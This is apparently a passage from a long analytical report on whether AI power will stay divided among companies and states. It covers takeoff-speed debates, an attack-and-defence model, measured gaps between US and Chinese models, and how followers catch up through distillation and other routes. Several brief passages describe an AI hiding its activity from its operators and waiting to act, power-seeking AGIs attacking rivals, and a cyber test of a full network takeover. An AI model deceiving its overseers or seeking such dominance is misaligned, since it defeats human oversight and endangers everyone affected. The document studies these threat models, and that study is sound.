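# Whether several AI powers can coexist if none gets far ahead

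## The claim that gradual progress keeps power divided

Artificial intelligence (AI) that could match or beat people at most intellectual work would give whoever controlled it great economic and military power. Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build it, and both governments take a close interest. People who study the long-run consequences disagree about how many of these actors will end up holding that power. Some expect one company or government to get far enough ahead to dictate to the rest. Others expect power to stay divided among several of them, usually arguing that if AI improves gradually, nobody will get far enough ahead to take over.

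The strongest version of the claim starts from the premise that any very powerful AI system will have predecessors that are only slightly weaker. Because many groups work on the same problem with much the same methods, the leader's rivals will have systems nearly as good as its own. They can make up a small shortfall by buying, copying or stealing the leader's technology, or by joining forces against it. To pull far ahead, the leader would have to out-invent everybody else combined, which is much harder than out-inventing the runner-up. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) set out to dispute a similar version he kept hearing, in which growth is continuous and many projects and factions share in it. He later found a flaw in one of his own key arguments, as he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

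### The terms

In a *multipolar* world, several independent companies or states hold advanced AI and none can dictate to the rest. For example, two American companies, a Chinese company and a European government might have systems of similar strength, and each could refuse the others' demands. In a *unipolar* world, one actor can dictate to all others, as a government could if its AI could shut down every rival's data centres and weapons at will. An *AI power* is a company or state able to build or control AI that is at or near the best in existence. This includes OpenAI but not a bank that pays for access to OpenAI's models.

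The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term *decisive strategic advantage* means a lead, in technology and otherwise, that is large enough for whoever holds it "to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*. The usual example is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. If the United States could have bombed every rival into submission then, it had a decisive strategic advantage, even though it never tried. It is doubtful that it could have, because it had few bombs at first and the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of a large part of its territory and army.

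*Gradual takeoff* means fast but continuous AI progress that takes years and involves many projects. Older texts call it slow or soft takeoff, which is misleading because the progress need not be slow. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and AI that could automate all of them. If general AI arrives this century, he estimates about a 50% chance that this takes under three years, 25% that it takes under one year and 10% that it takes under three months, though he warns that the numbers are not robust. A three-year passage from 20% to 100%, with dozens of increasingly capable models along the way, would be a gradual takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but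 is very steep.

### From Bostrom to Christiano

The argument goes back to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which readers mostly remember for the opposite conclusion. Bostrom argued that whether the frontrunner would get a decisive strategic advantage depends on how long the takeoff lasts and how far behind the runner-up is. If the takeoff lasts days and the runner-up is months behind, the leader finishes before anyone else has started, and a single winner is the natural result. If it lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time, and none may ever get far enough ahead to overwhelm the others.

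Davidson's range shows how much that comparison matters. A project six months behind would miss a three-month takeoff entirely, but would be advancing alongside the leader for all but the first six months of a ten-year one. Still, Bostrom allowed that the leader might gain a decisive advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast", as quoted in a chapter summary on the blog Productivity Readers, *Superintelligence* (2020).

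Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had challenged the single-winner view earlier, in a 2008 blog debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the theorist most closely associated with it. Hanson argued on economic grounds that progress comes mostly from many small innovations across the economy, and that an isolated project misses most of them. Groups that trade and share should outgrow a group that keeps its innovations to itself, so many parties would grow together even if growth were very fast.

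AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the gradual view its most cited form in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. The essay defines slow takeoff by a checkable condition, that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so even a "slow" takeoff would mean faster world growth than anyone alive has seen. Yudkowsky later responded to the essay passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

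Christiano expected gradual progress because a crude version of a technology is easier to build than a good one. He argued that a crude artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) would come first and have almost as large an effect. He granted that even this crude AGI would almost certainly bring a decisive strategic advantage if somebody dropped it into the world of 2018. But he expected that by the time AGI exists, weaker AI will already have transformed the economy and the armed forces it would have to beat.

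Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* quotes Christiano's expectation that other actors "will already have nearly-as-good-AGI", and then guesses at his unstated reasoning, which is that runners-up with nearly-as-good systems can fight back fairly well and soon reach the leader's earlier level, even though the leader has moved on by then. If that guess is right, the claim is stronger, because a follower only has to be hard to subdue, which is much easier than catching up with the leader.

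Yudkowsky's main reply was that continuous technology can have abrupt effects. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, it was almost critical but useless as a source of power. Similarly, an AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has reason to wait, but one developed two hours later might be able to hide everything and so have reason to act. A rival just short of such a threshold would have almost none of the leader's power, despite having nearly all of its technology.

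These examples show that Christiano's inference from similar technology to similar impact can fail, but not that AI contains a threshold of this kind. Yudkowsky offered his scenarios only as possibilities that nobody had ruled out. Issawiki describes a related case, in which progress is gradual until AI comes close to human level and then jumps. In that case, people could correctly describe the early progress as gradual and still be wrong about how many winners there would be.

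### Gradual progress, small gaps and divided power

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three questions as one: whether progress is gradual, whether the gaps between the leaders are small, and whether power stays divided.

Progress during the Industrial Revolution was gradual, but it still left large gaps between countries. Gradualists themselves favour the comparison, and Christiano's slogan for the future was that it would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Yet, as Kokotajlo points out, a handful of the most advanced countries carved up most of the world between them, and small advanced nations regularly beat much larger empires. He thinks any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not stood in the way. This history supports the claim within the leading group, whose members did keep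 one another in check. For everyone outside that group, it comes close to refuting the claim, because gradual progress does not settle who gets to be a close rival.

For small gaps without divided power, the clearest case is a model by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein. They imagine two power-seeking AGIs, one of which starts its takeoff first. Call the length of a takeoff T, the second system's lag L, the time a system needs to plan and carry out an attack A, and the time it needs to prepare a defence D. The first system can strike at T + A. The second is safe from L + T + D onwards. T appears on both sides and drops out, so there is a single winner whenever

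A < L + D.

Closing the gap protects the follower only when defence is quicker than attack. If, hypothetically, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 10, the follower survives a lag of 15 days but not one of 25. If an attack takes 10 days and a defence takes 12, the follower loses even with no lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's worked example, in which the lag lasts months while attacks and defences take days, gives a probability of at least 92% that there will be a single winner. Its inputs illustrate the method and are not estimates.

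Differences in definition explain most of the apparent conflict between the result that takeoff time doesn't affect the outcome and Bostrom's view that it is half of what matters. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define takeoff as ending when a system becomes able to attack or defend, so a follower that is most of the way through has no defence at all. Christiano's picture assumes instead that a system most of the way there can already do a lot to protect its owner. A key question is therefore whether partial capability gives partial protection, and the length of the takeoff affects polarity mainly through this. The model also assumes that an attack on an undefended rival always succeeds, that there is only one round, and that the two sides cannot bargain. All three assumptions are doubtful between states with nuclear weapons.

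Sotala reaches a similar conclusion without equations. He argues that an actor does not need to be ahead in everything. If attack is easier than defence, a fairly small edge in one crucial capability might be enough. For example, an AI might be better at biological attack than anyone is at defending against it. He adds two limits. The attacker must be able to rebuild afterwards, so an AI that runs on electricity from human-operated power plants gains little by killing the operators. Nations also avoid engineered plagues because the plagues can spread back to them. Both limits constrain a company or a state more than an AI acting for itself, so the argument applies better to runaway AI than to one government dominating another.

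Power can also stay divided when the gap is large. When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, most of the heavy weapons there were left over from the Soviet war that had ended in 1989, but the invasion still ended in political defeat for the United States. A technological lead helps in some kinds of contest, but not in governing people who do not want to be governed.

### Divided among whom, and for how long

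Whether power stays divided depends on who is counted. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count superintelligent AIs. In Hanson's gradual future, as a reader's comment under Sotala's post describes it, AIs slowly become better than people at more and more jobs until they dominate the economy. That world might have thousands of independent centres of power and no human in charge of any of them. Companies and states are the units that matter here, and the answer for one can also differ from the answer for the other. Five evenly matched companies could all be in one country whose government dictates to the rest of the world. Or two governments could each merge their companies into a single national project, which would end competition between companies at home and leave the world divided between two states.

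Christiano treats companies and states differently. In his 2019 exchange with Kokotajlo, he argued that a company that hoards its inventions gives up the income from selling them, so it can buy less computing power and its competitors overtake it. A project with more computing power than all others combined would already account for a large share of world spending, and he said it should then be called a coalition of states. But he fully accepted that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as growth accelerated. The two cases differ because a company has to earn its money or persuade investors to provide it, while a government can tax the whole economy, including the companies that trade and share, and spend the proceeds on a project that shares nothing. The trade half of the gradualist argument is therefore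 much weaker for states, where the stakes are highest.

Even if AI could give a state a decisive advantage, no state will necessarily gain one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage. In Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a technological lead of 20 to 30 years decided the outcome. The war is evidence about large leads, and it applies to small ones only if AI compresses decades of progress into a short time. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* distinguishes the thesis that AI capable of conferring a decisive strategic advantage is possible in principle from the thesis that the United States could actually get it in present circumstances, soon enough to justify the investment. Writers on this subject tend to merge the two, but the second also depends on what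 other states do in the meantime.

A world remains multipolar as long as the weaker powers can refuse the demands of the stronger ones. To do so, they usually need to be able to hurt the stronger power or do without it, which can be possible even when the powers are fairly unequal. A company that outsells its rivals cannot yet dictate to them, and a state with a larger economy cannot yet dictate to its neighbours. However, a self-reinforcing economic lead, which RAND calls decisive economic advantage, might let one power dictate to the others without attacking them.

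How long power must stay divided depends on the kind of contest. In the model of attack and defence, the contest ends once the follower has its defence, because it is then safe for good. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* instead describes an indefinite race, in which the aim is to stay ahead at all times. Its example is the naval race before the First World War. Germany passed five laws between 1898 and 1912 to enlarge its fleet, and in 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made the existing ones obsolete, including Britain's own. If AI is like that, ten years of divided power are weak evidence that the balance will last an eleventh, since each new generation of systems reopens the contest. For the division to count as persistent, power would at least have to stay divided through the takeoff itself, which lasts about three years on Davidson's middle estimate, and then through the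 arrival of significantly superhuman systems, which he expects within another year. The gradualist claim is stronger, because it requires power to stay divided for as long as a better system can still upset the balance.

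## How far apart the leading developers are

The gradualist claim depends on the leading developers staying close together. People measure the gap between them in three ways, which can give very different impressions of how far apart the same two models are.

The *score difference* is the number of points between two models on the same test. The *time lead* is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Nobody can observe this for current models because the follower has not caught up. Most estimates therefore use how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The *head-to-head win rate* is how often people prefer the leader's answer when both models get the same request.

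The same gap in scores can mean a long or a short lead in time, depending on how fast scores rise. If scores rise by 5 points a year, a developer 5 points behind is a year behind. If they rise by 60 points a year, it is one month behind. Win rates depend on what people ask, so two models might do equally well on easy questions even if only one could answer harder ones.

### The 2.7% lead on Arena

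Arena is a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers to the same request. It turns the votes into ratings like the Elo ratings of chess players. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the highest-rated American model in March 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 1,503, and the highest-rated Chinese model was Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, at 1,464. The survey describes this as a US lead of 2.7% and concludes that the gap has effectively closed. The press repeated the figure. For instance, *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that the American model led by "just 2.7%".

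That percentage means very little, because an Elo rating of zero doesn't mean zero ability, and whoever runs the rating system can start the scale anywhere. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the two models would be no different, but their ratings would be 503 and 464, and the American lead would be 8.4%. If it added 1,000 instead, the lead would be 1.6%.

What does carry meaning is the difference between two ratings, because it gives an expected win rate. If *d* is the difference in points, the stronger model should win a share of

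1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the comparisons. For 39 points this comes to about 56%. In other words, leaving ties aside, voters would prefer Claude's answer in 56 cases out of 100 and the Chinese model's in 44. The same formula, applied to other gaps that Stanford HAI reports, gives the last column below.

| Models compared | Points apart | Reported lead | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B (best closed and open models, May 2023) | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
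| o1 and DeepSeek-R1 (best US and Chinese models, February 2025) | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 (best closed and open models, March 2026) | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview (best US and Chinese models, March 2026) | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |

"Open" models here are *open-weight* models, which anyone may download and run. Developers of closed models keep them on their own servers and sell access.

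The large companies have also converged. In early 2023, OpenAI's best model was 205 points above Google's, which implies that voters would prefer it 76% of the time. By March 2026, the best models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another, so voters would prefer the highest-rated of the four to the lowest-rated only 53% of the time.

This is good evidence that the leading models are about equally pleasant to use for what people ask on Arena, but much weaker evidence that they are equally capable, because many requests are easy enough for all of them. Stanford HAI also cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that training on Arena-style data improves results on Arena-style tests, so a high rating may partly reflect such training. We also can't infer the Elo gap on one set of tasks from the gap on another. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, a personal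 page by tomwong001, describes a different Elo-type chart on which the American leader is about 450 points ahead, which would be a win rate of 93%. The page is a thin source, but a useful warning against treating Elo points from different charts as equivalent.

### Points and months on Epoch's index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch assumes that each model has a single underlying ability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. It then finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best predict all the observed scores. Because the calculation accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, a model does not get a high score just for doing well on easy tests.

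Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is on Arena. However, the best score has risen fairly steadily since September 2024, by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's estimate (other fits give 15), so a gap in points can be converted into time.

From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones, according to work by Emberson and Edwards summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months later. The previous measurement, covering January 2023 to October 2025, put the gap at three months and 7 points. Those earlier figures were very uncertain, with 90% ranges of 1.1 to 5.3 months and 0 to 14 points. The new averages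 fall well within those ranges, so they don't establish that the gap is widening. The gap disappeared for a while in 2024, when the open model Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model.

The two new figures do not seem to fit together. At 15 points a year, 8 points should take

8 / 15 × 12 = 6.4 months,

and yet Epoch reports four. The explanation is how Epoch decides that a follower has caught up. Every ECI score has a margin of error, so Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. If the open model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch counts it as having caught up. A statistical tie is enough, even when the open model's own score is lower. If Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag would be six months, which is close to what the points imply.

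For Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the measured lag depends heavily on whether close scores count as ties. Kimi came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so on a strict count Kimi was five months behind. But if Kimi's score counts as a tie with both Gemini 3 Pro's and the 154.2 that GPT-5.2 Pro scored in December, the lag is measured from the next record, set on 5 February, and is less than two and a half months. Counting ties this way also makes followers look closer when the data is noisier, because a tie is harder to rule out.

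Epoch AI finds that China as a whole has lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Every model that set a record on the index in that time was American. The best open-weight models of early 2026 were Chinese, so China's lag should be no longer than the four-month lag for open-weight models. The two figures must therefore differ because they cover different periods and count the lag differently.

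Other estimates are similar. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half. These probably don't independently confirm the figure, because Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, attributes the six-and-a-half-month estimate to an analysis of Epoch's index by the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

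The effect of a seven-month lag is easier to see on a scale with a true zero, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. A *capability ratio*, the leader's capability divided by the follower's at the same moment, makes sense only on such a scale. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that the length of software tasks models can complete, measured by how long a person would need, doubles about every four months. If the follower is on the same path, a four-month lag means the leader can do tasks twice as long, and a seven-month lag means tasks about 3.4 times as long. That is a big difference, although the same gap is also described as 2.7%.

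### How often the lead changes hands

The lead among American companies changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, by Epoch AI's count, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. In the scores Epoch published in 2026, for example, Google took first place with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and OpenAI took it back in December. Google returned to the top on 19 February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro overtook it two weeks later.

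Some of this turnover is noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex by less than a point, while the margin of error on each score spans about ten points. Revising the index can also change who was ahead. Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points above GPT-5.2 in an earlier edition by Epoch AI, but is slightly below it in the later one. The exact number of lead changes is therefore weak evidence. But if many of them are really ties, that equally supports the broader point that no company had a clear lead for long.

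The leading companies have also recovered from sizeable gaps. If ECI scores are converted into months at 15 points a year, OpenAI was 5.7 months behind the frontier trend in September 2024, Google DeepMind was 7.2 months behind in May 2024, and Anthropic was 7.1 months behind in February 2025. Those lags are about as long as China's average. About a year after its low point, Anthropic had the top-rated model on Arena.

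Meta is the most extreme case. In February 2026 it was 19.5 months behind because it had released nothing competitive for a long time. In April it released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 points to the best model's 157.7, and this cut its lag to about two months. A lag of a year and a half was evidently not permanent for a company with enough money and computing power. France's Mistral was also far behind that February, by 17.8 months, but it has much less of both, so Meta's recovery is little evidence of whether Mistral can catch up.

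Measures differ on whether Chinese models have ever led American ones. Stanford HAI writes that American and Chinese models have traded places at the top several times since early 2025, while on ECI a Chinese model has never been first. Both can be true, because Stanford HAI's claim is based on Arena, where voters compare answers to everyday requests, and ECI gives weight to hard problems. Hard problems probably matter more for the balance of power, since few people think a country could dominate another by being better at everyday tasks such as writing emails.

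### Tests that followers cannot prepare for

Developers can train their models on tasks that resemble a public benchmark, or on the benchmark itself. This is much harder with a private benchmark, whose questions nobody has published. The open-weight lag is about twice as long on private benchmarks. In the spring of 2026, it was four to six months across nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months across eight private ones.

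These figures measure, for each benchmark, the time between a closed model first reaching a given score, say 40%, and an open model reaching it. OpenAI's o1-preview reached several such scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 reached the same scores in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. On both sets of benchmarks, the lag was shortest around that time and has grown since.

The most likely explanation for the difference is that developers of open models have tuned them to public tests. Epoch AI suspects this too and warns that its own estimate of four months may therefore be too low. But the estimate from private tests may be too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can make a model perform worse than it should. OpenAI also had access to part of one private test, FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics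 problems. So the estimate of eight to ten months is better read as a sign that public tests understate the gap than as a precise number.

Government test results are consistent with this. In tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 4.6, which was already more than two months old, scored 63%, and GPT-5.5, released within a day of DeepSeek's model, scored 79%. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives both American models scores about 6 points higher than CAISI does, so comparing those scores with CAISI's score for DeepSeek would exaggerate the gap.

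For cyber tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the lag at four to seven months. A joint American and British assessment found Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, significantly below the latest American models in cyber capabilities, Heffernan reports. Kimi K3 had nonetheless come close to the top of several public rankings.

### Wide gaps behind close scores

Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of index matters. When Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026, it entered the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, in third place. Using that index, scaling01 calculated that it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier, but by ECI it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

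More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short programming problems, which are useful in everyday work and easy to train for. Moonshot's announcement was also selective. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks listed, but none of the 35 covered very long texts, cyber attack or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The ECI figure also has a weakness, because scaling01 computed it from early results before Epoch had published a score. Still, the author seems right that Kimi K3 had caught up in programming but not in general.

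Even ECI can hide a wide gap, because it combines benchmark results into one number. A large improvement in one ability may barely move the index if its other benchmarks do not test for that ability. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index by about 2 points, or less than two months of progress at the usual rate. But on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the model has to work out, Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up, while Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16% in July.

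The two results are from different months, so part of the difference is ordinary progress, and it doesn't mean that OpenAI is twice as far along as Anthropic. If the best score on a test can double between July and September, a 32-point gap on it may not take long to close. The example does matter for Sotala's argument that an edge in one crucial capability might be enough for an attack, because an actor could have such an edge while every general index showed a near tie. However, solving unfamiliar puzzles is probably not that kind of capability.

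One of AISI's cyber tests has the kind of threshold that worried Yudkowsky. A model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated computer network, and it takes over the network only if it completes every step. The first model to do so succeeded in April 2026, and a rival developer's model followed within weeks. That short gap is encouraging for the claim that power stays divided, at least among the top American companies. It doesn't help a developer that is six months behind, and even a few weeks' lead could be enough for an attack if one takes days.

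### Measurements from October and November 2026

Reports from the autumn of 2026 seem to contradict each other. On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in good news, but a Western source had reported a similar trend. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg's research arm had found a gap of 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year.

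On 27 November, seven weeks after the Chinese report, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, or 28% lower.

The figures that put China 3% behind and, seven weeks later, 28% behind use different scales, so China did not lose that much ground in between. The size of each percentage depends at least as much on the scale as on the models. Estimates in months changed much less. Ahmed cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months, which compares the Chinese model GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5, and a Mozilla estimate of three to six months. Epoch's estimate is almost the same as its average since 2023.

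The apparent gap also depends on when it is measured. New models come out every few weeks or months. Between its own releases, a developer falls another month behind each month, and then a release closes much of the gap in a day. China therefore appears to be catching up just after a big Chinese release and falling back just after a big American one. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that commentators constantly described China as catching up during a year in which evaluations consistently showed it behind, and this timing effect may be part of the reason. An average over many months is more informative than a single measurement, and such averages give no good evidence that the gap between the two countries has changed much in either direction.

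### Models that nobody outside can test

The evidence so far covers only models that outsiders have been able to test. Developers sometimes withhold their best systems for safety or commercial reasons, or to keep competitors from learning from them. For example, Epoch AI's table includes an unreleased Google DeepMind system for mathematics, but the index has no score for it.

If developers keep their models back for different lengths of time, the gap between released models is not the gap between what the developers actually have. The relation is

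actual lead = lead in releases + leader's delay − follower's delay.

Suppose a follower releases a model that matches one the leader released five months earlier. If the leader used its model internally for three months before releasing it and the follower for only one, the leader is seven months ahead. So release dates understate the gap only when the leader withholds its models for longer than the follower does, which is probably the case at present. scaling01 argues that American companies test their models for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese ones, which alone could add about a month.

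Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but some version of it had been available to the company's employees since 24 February, six weeks earlier. That delay is nearly as long as the median stay at the top of Epoch's index. A company that appears to have just taken the lead may therefore have led for twice as long as the public record shows, or a competitor may already be using a better model internally. Some of the 17 recorded changes of leader may reflect when companies released their models rather than which company had the best one.

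Backward-looking estimates also leave out any level that the follower has not reached yet. Kimi K3 was so far below Mythos Preview that Mythos Preview had no effect on K3's measured lag of four to five months. To include it, scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on ECI and extended the Chinese trend to that level. The trend would reach it in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced, with a range of about nine to 14 months. Using only the trends of the two fastest Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, shortened the estimate to a little under nine months. These are forecasts, and the Mythos Preview score is converted from Anthropic's own version of the index. But they suggest that the time until the follower has what the leader has today might be about twice the lag that the usual figures show.

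A withheld model brings in no sales, so the gap between released models is a reasonable guide to the positions of companies competing for customers. But the model's owner can still use it for research or for finding weaknesses in other people's software, and competitors might not know it exists. For a government that wants to know whether a rival could overpower it, the gap between released models is therefore closer to a lower limit on the real gap.

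## How followers catch up

A follower that stays four to seven months behind the leader must be improving just as fast, often with far less money and fewer chips. The follower can keep up because it soon gets much of what the leader learns. This spread of methods, models and know-how, called *diffusion*, happens through several channels, some of which a leader could close more easily than others. If a leader closed the important ones, today's small gaps might widen.

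### Methods, demonstrations and staff

Reading published research is the cheapest way for followers to learn the leaders' techniques. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) attributes the low training cost of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, to published techniques. One of them, called a mixture of experts, uses only part of the model for each piece of text. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion at a time, so it does about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a conventional model the same size. DeepSeek also saved on hardware by storing numbers in 8 bits. Several of these techniques came from American researchers, and DeepSeek published its own versions, so the leaders could learn from it too.

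Epoch's index shows a gap between open models and the frontier, which contradicts Grogan's conclusion that open models have caught up. Grogan also concludes that scale gives no lasting advantage. Shared methods help explain why followers stay close, but they cannot put a follower ahead because everyone has them.

Followers can sometimes catch up just by seeing that something works. OpenAI kept the training method of o1-preview secret, but everyone could see that a model trained to reason at length before answering did much better on hard problems. Knowing this probably helped DeepSeek match several of its scores within months. Suppose ten approaches look equally promising, each costs $50 million to try, and only one works. A leader that tries them one at a time will spend $275 million on average, while a follower that knows which one worked will spend $50 million. Even a follower that knows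 only that one of them works has an advantage, because it can keep going after several failures, when a leader might have given up.

Staff who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Meta hired many researchers from its competitors in the summer of 2025 and later recovered with Muse Spark, though it is hard to separate the new hires' contribution from that of Meta's computing power. Knowledge probably spreads this way more easily between companies in one country than between rival states, which can screen or forbid such moves.

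### Open weights and theft

When a developer releases a model's weights, others can train the finished model further without paying for its original development. Any developer with enough chips can therefore avoid falling far behind the best open model. American companies benefit too. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), the American developer Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model.

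Developers can stop releasing weights, though. Meta became known for its open Llama models, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark as available only through Meta's own service, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus is similarly closed. If Moonshot and the other companies that still publish strong models also stopped, the best open model would fall further behind by a month each month.

Stealing a closed model's weights would have the same effect as an open release, but for only one follower. At one byte per parameter, a model of DeepSeek-V3's size would fit on a portable drive, at 671 gigabytes. The thief would reach the leader's current level at once, but would not get the staff and methods that produce the next model, so it would have to steal again within months to keep up. Nobody can tell from public evidence how often this happens, because a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet.

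### Distillation

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A follower sends the teacher many requests and saves the answers. It then adjusts the student's parameters so that the student becomes more likely to give the same answers. Models write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and training reduces the quantity

loss = −Σ log p(tₖ | request, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁),

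where p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's k-th token, given the request and the tokens before it. If the student gives the right token a probability of 1%, that token adds 4.6 to the loss. At 90% it adds only 0.1.

The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that score well, so the answers need a grader. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against lists of criteria.

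Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. They most want the *reasoning trace*, the working that a model writes before its final answer. If the leader's model needed 100 attempts during training to solve a hard problem, the leader paid for all 100, but the follower pays for only one good solution.

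OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In February 2026 the company told Congress that DeepSeek was using new methods to hide its activity (Taipei Times, 2026). Anthropic published figures later that month and again in September, in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table counts exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer. Several of the later totals come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

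| Company | Disclosed in February 2026 | Disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total given here |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million, June and July |
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |

The totals do not give a growth rate, because they cover different periods and Anthropic may have become better at detecting these campaigns. Followers can redirect a campaign quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

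It is hard to doubt that these campaigns took place, because Anthropic traced some of the accounts to named researchers and senior staff. It is much less certain how much they contributed to Chinese models. The strongest claim comes from NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' strategy. The three American agencies add that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

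However, their advisory gives inconsistent dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but then the period is wrong. China rejects the accusations, and the American companies have a commercial interest in making them.

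A rough calculation suggests that distillation adds only a small amount of data to ordinary training. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, they would total about 150 billion tokens. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) puts the training text of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens, a hundred times as much. A follower first has to build a capable model from ordinary text, and then uses the teacher's answers to improve it. A small amount of data can still matter a great deal at that stage, because it trains the model to use what it has already learned.

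### What distillation cannot transfer

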